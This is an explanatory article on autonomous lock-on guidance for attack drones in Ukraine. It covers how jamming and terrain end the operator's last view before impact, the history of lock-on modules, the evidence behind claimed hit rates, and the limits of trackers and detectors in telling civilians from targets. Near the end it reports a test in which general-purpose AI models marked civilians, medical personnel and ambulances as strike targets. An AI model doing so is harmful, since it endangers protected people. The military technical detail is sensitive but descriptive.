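# Autonomous terminal guidance in Ukraine and the loss of the drone operator's final look before impact

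## What is an operator's final look, and why do drones lose it?

Terminal guidance is automatic steering during the last part of a weapon's flight, up to impact. Missiles have had it for decades. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies began to put it on small, cheap attack drones because the radio link between drone and operator often fails just before impact. A computer on the drone keeps a chosen object in the camera's view and steers into it, whether or not the operator can still watch. When the link fails, the operator loses the final look, which is the last view of the target and its surroundings while a person can still stop the attack.

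Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, defines as small, cheap, short-range aircraft that a pilot flies using a live video feed from on board. Attack versions carry explosives into the target and do not come back. Molloy's study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, puts Ukrainian production at 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025 and attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to tactical drones of all types.

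### One strike from launch to impact

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes how a sortie runs. A reconnaissance drone or some other sensor finds a target, and a commander asks the team to hit it. The pilot, often as far as 10 kilometres away, puts on goggles that show the view from the drone's forward camera. The drone has no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot steers by knowing the terrain and listening to a navigator, who can usually see both the FPV video and the feed from whatever is tracking the target. In good conditions, the team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact.

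FPV drones were developed from racing models and cannot really hover, fly slowly or linger, so near the target the pilot has to recognise it, line up and dive in more or less one movement. The drone carries a charge of up to 1.5 kilograms, which does not always explode on impact. By Jajcay's own count, 43 per cent of sorties ended with a working detonation on the intended target.

The final look happens during that approach and dive. By then, the report that started the attack may be 15 minutes old, but the drone's camera shows the place live and from close by. The pilot can check that the vehicle ahead is the one the navigator described, and notice somebody walking towards it who was not there before. If something is wrong, the pilot can pull away and try again, or give up the attack and put the drone down in an empty field.

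How much a pilot can make out varies. Many drones still send analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The study, by a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers. It also lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the strains on pilots. With a delay that long, a pilot can't react to a person who appears beside the target in the last second or two, even when the link is free of interference.

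The final look gives an operator the chance to stop, but even an operator with a clear view may not take it. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (Bellini, 2026) reported on footage that Russian military channels had celebrated as the killing of enemy forces, until independent monitors realised that the FPV drone's target was a young civilian. The pilot had about 15 seconds to look.

### Commands up, video down

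A radio-controlled FPV drone depends on two links. The operator sends commands on one set of frequencies, and the drone sends its video back on a separate channel (Ukrainska Pravda, *A shield against FPV drones*, 2025). The operator needs both links to steer by sight, and either can fail while the other works.

Jamming is radio noise that drowns out a signal at the receiver. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare officer quoted in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) compares the drone's signal to a song from a loudspeaker. The crude method is to drown it out with a bigger loudspeaker. If the listener can still pick out the words, a better method is to play a second rapper at the same speed, so that the two voices blur together.

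Of the two receivers, only the one for commands is on the drone, so the signal from a jammer beside the target grows stronger relative to the operator's as the drone approaches. Soldiers and vehicles carry jammers for this purpose. Ukrainska Pravda reports that a typical set that radiates in all directions protects a circle of 200 to 300 metres, while a directional antenna can reach several kilometres if its crew knows where to point it. The small sets therefore tend to cut the command link during the final approach. The Modern War Institute at West Point likewise says that the operator can no longer guide the drone along its terminal path.

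What a drone does after losing its control signal depends on its programming. Some keep flying, others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal, and a basic FPV drone may crash. The video link can keep working after the control link fails. Ukrainska Pravda published footage from a jammed Russian drone with the caption "RXLOSS", a warning that the drone is no longer receiving its controller's signal. The warning arrived over the video link, so somebody was still receiving pictures after the pilot had lost control.

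Jammers can also target the video. The noise then has to reach the pilot's receiver, and it covers the image on the pilot's screen. Operators call this a "curtain", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian forces enhance reconnaissance UAVs with electronic warfare against anti-aircraft drones*, which describes a Russian device that suppresses the video but not the control signal. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", thinks this has become the main Russian method at the front. In 112.ua's *Russian EW blinding Ukrainian FPV drones*, he says the purpose is to blind the operator just before the strike, and calls the approach entirely correct from the Russian point of view. Ukraine has similar equipment. EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils Portable System to Jam FPV Drones* describes a module that suppresses FPV video on several bands, with a claimed range of up to 2 kilometres.

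The final look needs both a working video link and a working control link, and it ends when either one fails. A pilot whose screen has gone blank may still be able to steer the drone off course, but would be deciding from the last good frame, with no way to tell whether anyone has since stepped into view.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of the sorties that Jajcay counted, unannounced Ukrainian jamming in another 3 per cent, and interference from other drones in at least 3 per cent more. Those figures come from one team in a sector with heavy fighting, where commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly running. Molloy found that control frequencies had spread from two main bands in 2023 to a range of roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more than the jammers along the front can cover, so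 many drones still arrive with both links intact.

Fibre-optic drones send video and receive commands through a thin cable that unwinds behind them, so radio interference doesn't affect the link. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), they now make up 70 per cent of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones, up from about a fifth. The cable sometimes fails, but as long as it holds, the pilot keeps the final look until the drone hits. Jajcay notes that the cable can snag on obstacles, and that a pilot who doubles back or circles a target risks tangling it, which makes a second approach after a doubtful first one harder than with a radio drone.

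### Losing the link with no jammer present

A drone can also lose contact with its operator by flying too low. The frequencies in use need a nearly clear line between the antennas, and terrain or the curve of the earth blocks that line beyond a limit called the radio horizon. A drone flying high is well inside this limit, but a target on the ground is often beyond it, so the drone may lose the link as it descends.

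As an example with invented figures, suppose the operator's antenna stands 5 metres above flat ground, the target is 10 kilometres away, and a row of trees 20 metres tall stands 1 kilometre short of the target. A straight line from the antenna over the treetops passes about 22 metres above the target. To hit the target, the drone has to descend below that height, which puts the trees between it and the antenna. Radio waves bend a little around obstacles and partly pass through foliage, so in practice the link tends to fade before it breaks.

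Jajcay considered the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle to using these drones well, and terrain caused much of the problem. Some targets were out of reach only because they were behind a hill or a tall building. Pilots worked around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia would carry it there after they lost control. The effect of losing the link is visible in FPV footage from the war, which often breaks up or cuts out shortly before the hit, as TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* pointed out.

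A relay drone overhead can restore the line of sight when one is available. A satellite link also gets around hills, but it too can drop. Dmytro Zhluktenko of Ukraine's 413th drone regiment explains in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that the Hornet, a strike drone that Ukrainian forces fly through a Starlink terminal, can lose its signal in sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive. Presumably the antenna no longer faces the satellites. Because the drone attacks in a steep dive, the operator may lose sight of the target just before impact, even without enemy jamming.

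### What lock-on changes

A drone that keeps flying on its last heading can hit a parked vehicle but will probably miss a moving one. Lock-on, when the software receives an object in the image to follow, lets the drone correct its own course. TWZ made this distinction early, when the first Ukrainian videos of "automated" strikes appeared and it was unclear whether they showed real tracking or only an autopilot holding course.

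Russian forces later intercepted video from a Ukrainian drone that plainly had a lock-on function, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the recording. The signal-loss warning appears several times early on. At 56 seconds a menu appears, and the drone waits for someone to confirm a target. About six seconds later the caption changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone then flies at the locked point with no further input. If the link had failed permanently before the menu appeared, the drone would have had no target to attack.

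Other systems follow a similar sequence. According to CSIS, a pilot using the guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law flips a switch, a red square closes around the target, and the onboard software takes the controls. With the VGI-9, another widely used system, the pilot can still nudge the drone with the right-hand stick after lock-on if the link survives. Lock-on therefore does not by itself end the final look, because a pilot with a working link can keep watching and, if the system accepts an override, break off the attack. Without the link, the drone continues towards an object that a person approved seconds earlier.

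The table sets out four situations that come up repeatedly in this war.

| Situation | Who chose the object | Who can still stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full video and control | The pilot | The pilot, for as long as a command can still take effect |
| Video without effective control | The pilot | Nobody; the pilot can only watch |
| Lock-on, then a lost link | The pilot, at lock-on | Nobody, unless the link returns |
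| A drone built with no link | Planners, if they programmed one particular object before launch; otherwise the software, within an area or category that people set | Nobody after launch |

### Operator-locked and machine-selected strikes

The middle column matters as much as the right-hand one. In an operator-locked strike, a person chooses the particular object and the software only follows it to impact, whereas in a machine-selected strike, the software chooses the particular object within an area or category set by people.

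Suppose two drones each destroy a truck while out of contact with any operator. The first drone's pilot saw the truck on screen, judged it to be military and locked on two seconds before the link failed. The second drone was sent to patrol a stretch of road and hit trucks. The pilot may have misjudged the first truck, but nobody looked at the second before the attack, so nobody could have noticed if it was civilian.

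Practitioners describe Ukrainian practice as operator-locked. CSIS reports that the armed forces use the term "last-mile navigation" for guidance that begins once the drone is within sight of the target and the operator has confirmed it, and Zhluktenko likewise says that the operator still chooses the target. But the technology for drones to choose their own targets is close. CSIS also describes ZIR, a Ukrainian kit whose software recognises infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars without a pilot's help. Its makers want a drone that can search a given zone and attack what it finds there with no communication. US policy defines an autonomous weapon by much the same ability, to select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

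At least one case has been reported on the Russian side. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) writes that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage, with object-recognition code they could still read. The code alone does not show whether the drone chose its own target, because the same software can pick out a target or help a pilot mark one.

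Some cases are borderline. If the software draws boxes around five vehicles and the pilot accepts one, the strike is operator-locked because a person chose that vehicle. If the tracker later slips onto the car next to it, the strike has gone wrong but is still operator-locked, because the software was meant to follow the pilot's choice. In a machine-selected strike, the software picks the target, but a person watching the video can still call off the attack if the link holds.

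## Why did electronic warfare lead drone makers to automatic lock-on?

Russian and Ukrainian forces both began flying FPV drones in late 2022, and by 2023 the drones were indispensable to both armies, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Both sides responded with jammers, which they at first reserved for their most valuable equipment. By late 2024 soldiers also had jammers in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Hit rates fell as jamming spread. Max Makarchuk, the head of AI at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence start-ups, told Reuters in an interview carried by Kyiv Post in July 2024 that his organisation was already planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone.

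Besides changing frequencies, drone makers looked for ways to fly the last part of the flight without a radio link. From about mid-2023, both sides worked on machine vision, the image recognition behind lock-on, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The Institute says Ukraine wanted it because too many drones lost the operator's signal before reaching their targets.

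### The first lock-on drones

Russia fielded automatic lock-on first, in the second half of 2023, on the Lancet-3, a purpose-built attack drone that costs far more than an FPV. The lock-on did not work well. In footage from late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. By February, Western experts doubted that it could reliably recognise objects.

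FPV versions appeared at about the same time. On 6 January 2024 the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that he had intercepted video from a Russian FPV drone with automatic target acquisition. Ukraine's first public example followed in March, when the fundraiser Serhii Sternenko posted footage from two mechanised brigades. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* describes how the pilot locks on, Russian jamming cuts the link, and the drone still hits. Sternenko said that the technology needed more work and asked the public for 50 million hryvnias (about $1.2 million) to buy more than 1,300 such drones, or roughly $900 each. Jajcay put the materiel for an ordinary FPV sortie at about $500, but guidance accounts for only part of the difference because Sternenko's order included night-capable and fixed-wing models.

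### Fibre-optic cable got there sooner

For most of 2024, lock-on disappointed both armies. The head of one Ukrainian manufacturer blamed weak guidance algorithms and the placement of Russian jammers, many of which were along the front line instead of beside the target. A jammer at the front line can cut the link before the pilot has found anything to lock onto. Viktor Sakharchuk of the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics told Kirichenko (2025) that badly trained do-it-yourself kits also reached the front in large numbers that year and soon failed.

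Controlling drones through a cable, a much older technology, got around jamming. In early 2024 Ukrainian forces found a Russian FPV drone with a 10-kilometre coil of optical fibre. Somebody had proposed the idea at a Ukrainian defence ministry hackathon that January, but the ministry's developers did not pursue it because they thought the fibre too fragile. From mid-2024 Russian units used fibre-optic drones to hit armoured vehicles that jammers had protected, and Ukraine had to catch up.

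In May 2025, a Ukrainian developer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still described it as "raw". The developer said it generally worked on fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble getting within range, homed in poorly on moving targets and carried cameras that could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS found that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, only about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using such drones at scale.

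*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, goes too far in saying that the fibre-optic drone made the jamming race obsolete. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Reuters report from November 2025, still described jammers as ubiquitous along the front. Most drones still used radio in the first half of 2025, partly because 10 kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of an FPV, and several pilots whom Jajcay met refused to fly with it. The cable can also lead enemy troops back to the operator.

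### Modules for less than $100

In 2025 lock-on became a cheap part that manufacturers could add to an ordinary FPV drone. A year earlier, Makarchuk had estimated the cost of a simple version at $150 per drone. By mid-2025 The Fourth Law was selling its TFL-1 module, a camera with a small computer, for about $70. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* that thousands were already at the front.

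The TFL-1 steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres. Joanna Kakissis watched a test flight in a field outside Kyiv for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and a red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock. He let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The head of the test team said the software had learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, and a human always selects the target. One car in an empty field is about the easiest test for the software. A newer version can lock onto targets up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour, according to DroneXL (2026).

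TAF Drones, another Ukrainian manufacturer, announced its own module in June 2025 with the slogan "Alone. Without you." The module can track a stationary target from up to 500 metres away but a moving one from only 150, according to company figures reported by Kyiv Post. A typical portable jammer reaches further than 150 metres, so a pilot attacking a moving vehicle with its own jammer would often lose the link before the module could lock on. TAF also lists an option to abort the attack mid-flight, which presumably works only while the drone can still receive a command.

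Swift Beat, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's American venture, now trades as Perennial Autonomy. It supplies complete drones instead of add-on parts. Its Bumblebee is an FPV quadcopter. In April, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* that Ukraine had received tens of thousands of them, citing a source close to the company who spoke to the defence publication Janes. The software marks possible targets and the operator chooses one, so these are operator-locked strikes. The source said the company does not support fully autonomous target selection.

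Accounts differ on how much the Hornet, Perennial Autonomy's fixed-wing drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, does without its operator. Janes describes the drone's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Ukraine's defence ministry, in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), says that AI on drones of this class identifies targets in the final phase of flight. In Zhluktenko's account, however, the operator still chooses the target. Neither Perennial Autonomy nor the Ukrainian army answered questions about AI's role in the decision to strike, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

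### Russian lock-on programmes

Russian developers presented the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. Once the operator designates a target, the drone homes in on it without further contact. According to Russian specialists, its autopilot navigates by comparing the camera image with maps loaded before launch, so it does not need satellite navigation either.

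A second Russian design appears to go further, reportedly selecting its own targets and striking without an operator's approval. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described these drones as flying in groups of up to six, with wings painted different colours so that they can recognise each other. Each has a 3-kilogram warhead, a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder and an Nvidia Jetson computer. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in what still looked like trials. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which relays reporting by Le Monde, mentions a Russian V2U drone with a range of 100 kilometres that Ukrainian experts believed was entering mass production. The V2U is probably the same aircraft, since one version of the drone that flies in groups has a petrol engine and a similar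 range.

In mid-2025, Azhnyuk estimated that Russian developers were about a year behind his own company. He is a competitor, and he admitted that he might not know everything. His estimate is also hard to reconcile with the reports of the six-drone type, because he was then predicting only the first demonstrations of full autonomy by the end of the year. Much of the public knowledge of Russian drones comes from Ukrainian specialists who examine wreckage and intercepted video, so more is known about the drones' components than about how often they hit their targets.

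Russia has also worked on keeping operators in contact with their drones. By December 2025 some Shahed long-range drones carried cameras and mesh modems, radios that pass a signal from one drone to the next. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) reports that operators used this equipment to pick targets from live video and steer past decoys. Other Shaheds had a small computer connected to an infrared camera, probably for matching terrain. Kryzhanivska also reports Starlink terminals on Russia's Molniya strike drones. Russia has since flown some Molniyas without any antenna.

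### How common is lock-on in 2026?

Neither side has published how many of its drones have target lock. Zhluktenko told Business Insider in August 2026 that a large share of modern Ukrainian drones had it, according to 24 Канал. That month, Small Wars Journal (2026) called flight without a constant live human link "fairly common in Ukraine". In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, the defence journalist David Axe (2026) writes that short-range FPV drones began receiving AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones for targets well behind the front.

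A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That means over 5,000 guided attacks with one model in one summer. The wider campaign's targets include cargo trucks, fuel tankers, railway wagons and ships up to 150 miles behind the front, according to TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*.

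The share of strikes that use lock-on is probably much lower for FPV drones. Reuters counted dozens of Ukrainian guidance systems in November 2025, some of them installed in thousands of drones. The TFL-1 had reached about 20 brigades by then, and dozens of units were flying the company's own drone by October 2026. But even 100,000 modules would equip only about 2 per cent of the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine builds each year. Lock-on is now ordinary equipment at the front, and the Hornet normally attacks with it, but the public figures don't show that most FPV strikes use it.

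### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

Manufacturers and officials often say that AI guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent, but the 80 per cent figure began as a prediction. Both figures come from a July 2024 interview in which Makarchuk said that most FPV units were hitting with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent, and predicted 80 per cent for AI-operated drones. Reuters still reported this as a prediction in November 2024. By October 2025, Kirichenko's article for the US Army War College stated that AI "has already boosted" accuracy to around 80 per cent, without naming a source.

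CSIS gives different figures: 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that these were correct. They may well be, but the interviewees' agreement is weaker evidence than a count of flights, and some of the companies sell the systems. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, but its ranges allow anything from three and a half to eight times.

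DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that a brigade's preliminary data showed a rise in hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent with the TFL-1. According to Velhan's report, all of the first ten test launches hit, but after the Nemesis brigade bought 100 modules, a pilot there said that roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. If the module's true hit rate in those conditions were 80 per cent, 20 strikes would produce ten or fewer hits about one time in 400. At Jajcay's 43 per cent, they would produce ten or more about one time in three. The early strikes don't support the 80 per cent figure, but they can't settle the module's value either, because the crews were still learning and the brigade may have used the modules against targets that jamming had put out of reach.

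According to DroneXL (2026), the Bumblebee's direct-hit rate of more than 70 per cent comes from a sales pamphlet that the New York Times reporter C. J. Chivers obtained. Soldiers and developers quoted in his report were blunter about such weapons, which Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarises as still brittle, with short battery lives, and often less precise than a skilled pilot.

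| Claimed hit rate | Who made the claim | What it rests on | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50% rising to about 80% | Makarchuk of Brave1 | An estimate of current strikes and a forecast | None reported |
| 10–20% rising to 70–80% | Officers and companies interviewed by CSIS | Agreement among interviewees | None reported |
| 20% rising to 80%, TFL-1 | One brigade, through DroneXL | Preliminary data on hits | None reported |
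| 10 of 10, then about half of 20, TFL-1 | Soldiers, through Velhan | Test launches, then combat strikes | Users' own counts only |
| More than 70%, Bumblebee | The maker's pamphlet, through DroneXL | Direct hits | None reported |

### What one team's record suggests

Jajcay has nothing to sell, and his 43 per cent figure counts a mission as a success only if the team also identified the target correctly. When he included missions that the team had turned down in advance because of weather, faults or interference, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. The same team could truthfully report either figure. A company could therefore show a large improvement without any change in the drones by comparing one unit's success rate per mission requested with another unit's rate per mission launched.

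His figures also roughly indicate how much lock-on could add. Jamming and interference together ended about 37 per cent of sorties. In another 10 per cent or so, the drone hit but the charge failed. If lock-on had prevented all of the losses to jamming and interference, and those drones' charges had failed as often as the others, the success rate would have risen to about 73 per cent. That is close to what the companies advertise, but it assumes that no drone was jammed before its pilot could lock on.

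Other estimates of the losses are much higher. DroneXL (2026) cites a report in The Times that jamming makes roughly 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach their targets. Sectors differ, and jamming may have worsened since Jajcay left, but 90 per cent is hard to reconcile with his record from one of the most heavily contested parts of the front.

Axe replies to Jajcay that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. Even if Axe is right, several of Jajcay's complaints remain. A quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground. Few could see at night, in a winter with 14 hours of darkness a day. Most sorties attacked targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and fewer than 10% made a precision strike that no other weapon could have made.

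### What a hit rate leaves out

All these figures measure whether the drone reached the target its operator chose. A strike that destroys a truck on an empty road counts as one hit, and so does one that also kills a family walking past. If the truck was civilian, hitting it still counts as a success for the guidance system, though not under Jajcay's stricter rule, which required his team to identify the target correctly.

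Better guidance could still reduce harm to bystanders. A drone that misses may explode somewhere nobody chose. CSIS reports that guided systems often need one or two drones per target where crews used to send eight or nine, which should mean fewer stray explosions. But better guidance also lets crews attack targets they would previously have left alone. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about a strike from 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and said that without the guidance his unit "simply could not hit it". The published hit rates don't show which effect is larger, because none includes information about who was near the impact point.

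### Was jamming really the reason?

Jamming explains well why drone makers turned to automatic lock-on when they did. Interest in machine vision grew as jammers spread in 2023, and the Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters in 2024 named jamming as the main problem. But demand for lock-on grew even after fibre-optic drones offered a way around jamming, which suggests that jamming was not the only problem.

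Another reason for automatic lock-on is that it requires less pilot skill. An FPV pilot has to control pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, and even the basic Ukrainian course takes about five weeks. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Skill must also explain most of the gap in Makarchuk's figures between new pilots, at 10 per cent, and experienced units, at 30 to 50 per cent, because both fly against the same jammers.

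Moving targets are hard to hit even with a perfect link. A pilot who chases a vehicle from behind has time to correct, but one who attacks from the side must keep realigning, and one who attacks head-on has very little time. Signal delay makes this worse, because the pilot steers towards a place the vehicle has already left. During the two-to-three-second delay that CSIS describes, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres. Software on the drone avoids this delay by working from the current image.

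Terrain and distance can also break the link between drone and operator. The first TFL-1 tests included targets in "radio shadow", where a hill or building blocks the signal. The Fourth Law told CSIS that guidance would let fixed-wing drones attack beyond the radio horizon, extending their reach by 48 to 96 kilometres. The Hornet operates at ranges where no ordinary ground antenna could keep the link during a dive, even without jamming.

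If the claims hold, the savings are large. At Jajcay's price of about $500 a sortie, eight or nine drones cost $4,000 to $4,500, while two drones with $100 modules cost $1,200. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics says that autonomy lets one operator control more drones at once. This benefit is unrelated to jamming, and it leaves each drone with less of the operator's attention.

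It is hard to say how much of the recent success is due to the software. A Hornet operator with the call sign Chicago told NV that he would not credit the rise in efficiency to one drone, because tactics, crew experience and cooperation with intelligence units had all improved at the same time. Jamming seems to have started the search for lock-on, but its other advantages give both armies reasons to keep it. Without jamming, many pilots would probably still let the software fly the last few hundred metres, but more of them would be able to watch.

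## What does a locked-on drone follow once the operator's picture is gone?

A locked-on drone flies towards whatever part of its camera picture best matches a stored record of the object the pilot marked. The camera still works even if the pilot's screen has gone blank, and a small onboard computer compares each new frame with that record.

### From a mark on the screen to a turn in the air

Suppose a pilot marks a truck on a dirt road. The software stores how that part of the picture looks, mainly its outline, texture and contrast with the road. In the next frame, the truck is slightly larger and in a slightly different place, because both it and the drone have moved. The program searches near the old position for the area that best matches the stored record and puts a box around it. If the box is left of centre, the drone turns left. The cycle repeats many times a second until the drone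 hits what is in the box.

Ukrainian systems add to this basic loop. Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko's *Robot war is delayed* lists the VGI-9's stages as its developers explained them: the camera supplies a frame, the software cleans it up and picks out contours, a neural network recognises objects and motion, and the autopilot acts on the result. In The Fourth Law's module, according to CSIS, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's edges. Kollen Post's *AI drones in Ukraine*, in the Kyiv Independent, compares lock-on to the focus tracking in any decent camera. A sports photographer's camera can keep a runner in focus even after the runner twists an ankle.

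From 400 metres a truck is a small dark block, but from 40 metres it looks ten times as large and shows its doors, roof and load, so many trackers update their stored record of it as the drone closes in. If some of the hedge behind the truck gets into the box, the hedge becomes part of the record and the next match may take in more of it, which engineers call drift. A tracker that never updates its record avoids drift but soon loses the truck because it no longer looks like the first picture.

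Each match produces a score for how closely the new area resembles the stored one. A low score means the tracker may have lost the truck. The score can't show whether the truck is the right target, because the program only compares new areas with earlier pictures of the truck.

### Following a patch or recognising a tank

Software can also recognise kinds of object. Developers train a detector on many labelled pictures until it can draw a box around an object in a new picture and give it a category, such as "tank", and a confidence score. Unlike a simple tracker, which follows anything the pilot marks, including a bush, a detector finds only the categories it was trained on, but it can find them without the pilot marking them first.

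The detectors on Ukrainian drones have to run on small, cheap chips. The Kyiv Independent reports that much of the software builds on free programs such as YOLOv8, a widely used detector. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the newspaper that Ukraine has collected an enormous amount of footage since 2022, but mostly from cheap analogue cameras.

Many systems combine tracking and recognition. The TFL-1 has manual tracking, AI targeting and a neural-network mode tuned for armoured vehicles, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes it, says recognition lets the drone stay locked on a vehicle passing through shadows or along a treeline, where a tracker locked onto a set of pixels would fail. If he is right, bystanders benefit too, because a drone that stays locked on its target is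 less likely to strike somewhere else.

Recognition software can also shift the pilot's mark onto an object it recognises. Mex, the pilot who described the 20-kilometre strike to Pavlov and Hunder, said his system has a "memory bank" trained on motorcycles, cars and so on. If he sets his mark when a car is still 2 or 3 kilometres away, the software adjusts to the car. This helps when there is only one car on the road, but if a military pickup and a farmer's van are side by side, the software could settle on either, and the pilot can correct it only while he still has a picture.

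The pilot may not have seen the object at all. In Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026), a user praises the software because it can put a square on a target a kilometre away that the pilot can't see. A pilot who accepts the square has chosen the object but has relied on the detector to identify it.

The record can also come from a file loaded before launch. After debris from a Lancet fell in central Kyiv in July 2026, the retired Ukrainian major Oleksii Hetman said in TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* that such drones store an image of the object they must find. This use of a preloaded image was still unusual. Meduza (2026) reported that, up to that summer, both armies had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target.

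### What the software leaves out

A simple tracker stores only the marked object. If that object is a truck, the tracker holds no information about the people beside it, the house behind it or the pilot's reason for attacking. The table lists some important changes that would have little effect on the tracker, and shows what a detector could add.

| What changes after lock-on | Effect on a simple tracker | What a category detector could add |
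|---|---|---|
| A person walks up to the truck | None, unless the person hides part of it | A "person" box, if the person is large enough in the picture |
| The crew get out and raise their hands | None, while the truck stays in view | "Person" boxes, but nothing about surrender unless developers trained it on such gestures |
| Soldiers leave and civilians get in | None | Possibly "person" boxes outside, but the vehicle is still a "truck" |
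| A similar truck drives past | The box may jump to the other truck | Little, because both are "trucks" |

Correctly detecting a person doesn't change the attack unless developers have also written a rule that connects the detection to the steering. Wild Hornets, a group of Ukrainian volunteer engineers, demonstrated detection without such a rule in 2024. Their video, described in Euromaidan Press' *They evolve*, shows the view from an experimental FPV drone that outlines people in green. When the crosshairs settle on someone, the outline turns red and tracking begins. The drone also seems to swerve slightly when somebody throws an object at it. The software could locate several people at once, but the demonstration presented them all as possible targets.

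Recognising civilian cars is militarily useful for a kit such as ZIR because both armies use civilian vehicles for much of their transport to and from the front. According to Calibre Defence, software can readily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look unlike almost anything else around them. A civilian vehicle in military use is very difficult to identify as such unless the drone's camera catches uniformed soldiers getting in. A detector can correctly label the vehicle as a van without determining whether it is carrying ammunition or a family.

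Detectors do no better with people. Bondar says they can tell a tank from a human, but that telling a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, "has not been solved". Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, argued in Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* that to replace a human operator, AI needs what soldiers call situational awareness, which includes watching something move and working out what it is doing. Recognizing that someone is surrendering or carrying a wounded man to a car requires this kind of awareness.

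Much larger AI models also make serious mistakes with such scenes. The American company Vals AI found that leading general-purpose systems marked civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as strike targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). One comparison gave 14 systems an AI-generated image and a prompt describing wounded people and medics. The test suggests that more computing power alone wouldn't fix the problem, but it can't show how often a TFL-1 would fail, because these systems are not drone trackers.

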